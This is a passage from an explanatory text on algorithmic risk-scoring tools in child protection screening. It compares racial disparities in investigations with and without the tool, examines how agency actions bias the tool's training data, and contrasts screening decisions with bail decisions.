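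The tool changed decisions at the top of the range. Workers investigated 77 percent of the reports that met the cutoff, up from 65 percent before the tool, and 49 percent of the others, down from 61 percent. The increase appeared even where the fault had removed the mark. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to warning signs in a family's records. But most of the reports that lost the mark still had fairly high scores, so workers may have been responding to the number itself.

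### Racial gaps depend on the comparison

Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often workers investigated reports about Black children and other children. They then simulated a rule that selected the same total number of reports for investigation, choosing those with the highest scores.

| Arrangement | Reports with a Black child investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap in percentage points |
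|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 |

By this measure, workers' discretion kept the racial gap smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*.

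Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. Two of the three helped develop such risk tools. Their paper compares decisions on nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county adopted the tool. Before adoption, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or about 31 percent. It also reduced the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, although that estimate is less certain.

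So the tool seems to have reduced the racial gap, while the earlier study found no change. The newer study has many more years of data. The effect was also concentrated among reports scoring 18 or more, where the gap fell by 6 points. The earlier study also estimated a reduction for reports at the top of the range, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Across all reports, the gap began to widen again in later years, though the reduction lasted among those with the highest scores.

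These findings can both be true because they compare different arrangements. Workers using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, and probably a smaller one than workers produced without it. The second improvement came mainly from making investigation the default for the highest scores, which left workers less discretion to treat Black and white families differently.

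A smaller gap could still be harmful if it came from ignoring children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a decline in the share of reports that workers screened out and that were followed by the agency removing a child within six months. It fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. This is reassuring, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes in how the agency removed children explain the decline.

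The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills also found a smaller racial gap in investigations among teams with the tool, mainly because they investigated far fewer Black children with low scores. But only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant fall in health disparities, but that result came from a software error. The corrected estimates still point to smaller disparities, but chance could explain the difference.

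### How screening differs from bail

A judge usually sets bail alone, while the Colorado teams had to agree. A team may notice more, and one uneasy member can make everyone reconsider, as happened in both of the Douglas County cases. Sharing a decision may also spread the blame for it. Grimon and Mills, who did not assign team sizes at random, found some signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but no clear evidence that they protected children better. No study here compares a team with one person working alone.

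A child protection agency also differs from a judge in that it helps bring about the outcome its tool predicts. The agency takes part in removing children, whereas police make the arrests that count against a judge's release decisions. Suppose each of two groups of 100 families includes 10 children in serious danger, spread evenly among the families. The agency investigates 60 families in the first group and 30 in the second, and removes every endangered child it finds. It will remove 6 children from the first group and 3 from the second. A tool trained on those records will rate the first group as twice as risky, although the danger is the same.

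A study that judges the tool by later removals may repeat the error. The hospital records in the Colorado trial provide a check that doesn't depend on removals. Children with higher scores also had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, so the score was measuring more than the agency's own habits. Hospital records have gaps too, since many cases of neglect never lead to a hospital visit.

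Finally, the cautious choice in child welfare is to investigate, which lets a caseworker see the home and talk to the child before the agency decides whether to remove the child. Detaining a defendant, by contrast, prevents the court from learning what that person would have done if released. An agency can therefore reasonably investigate at a much lower risk than would justify removal. If missing a child in danger is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 5 percent for investigating.

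An agency with too few investigators to visit every family above such a threshold has to decide which families a visit would help most, and these may not be the ones with the highest scores. About 30 percent of the children with the highest score in the Colorado trial had already been through an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might reveal little. Visiting a child with a low score and an unexplained injury may be a better use of the investigator's time. This distinction between risk and the effect of acting on it, which the Utah researchers also drew for cash bail, gives caseworkers a good reason to take a high score seriously and still screen out the report.
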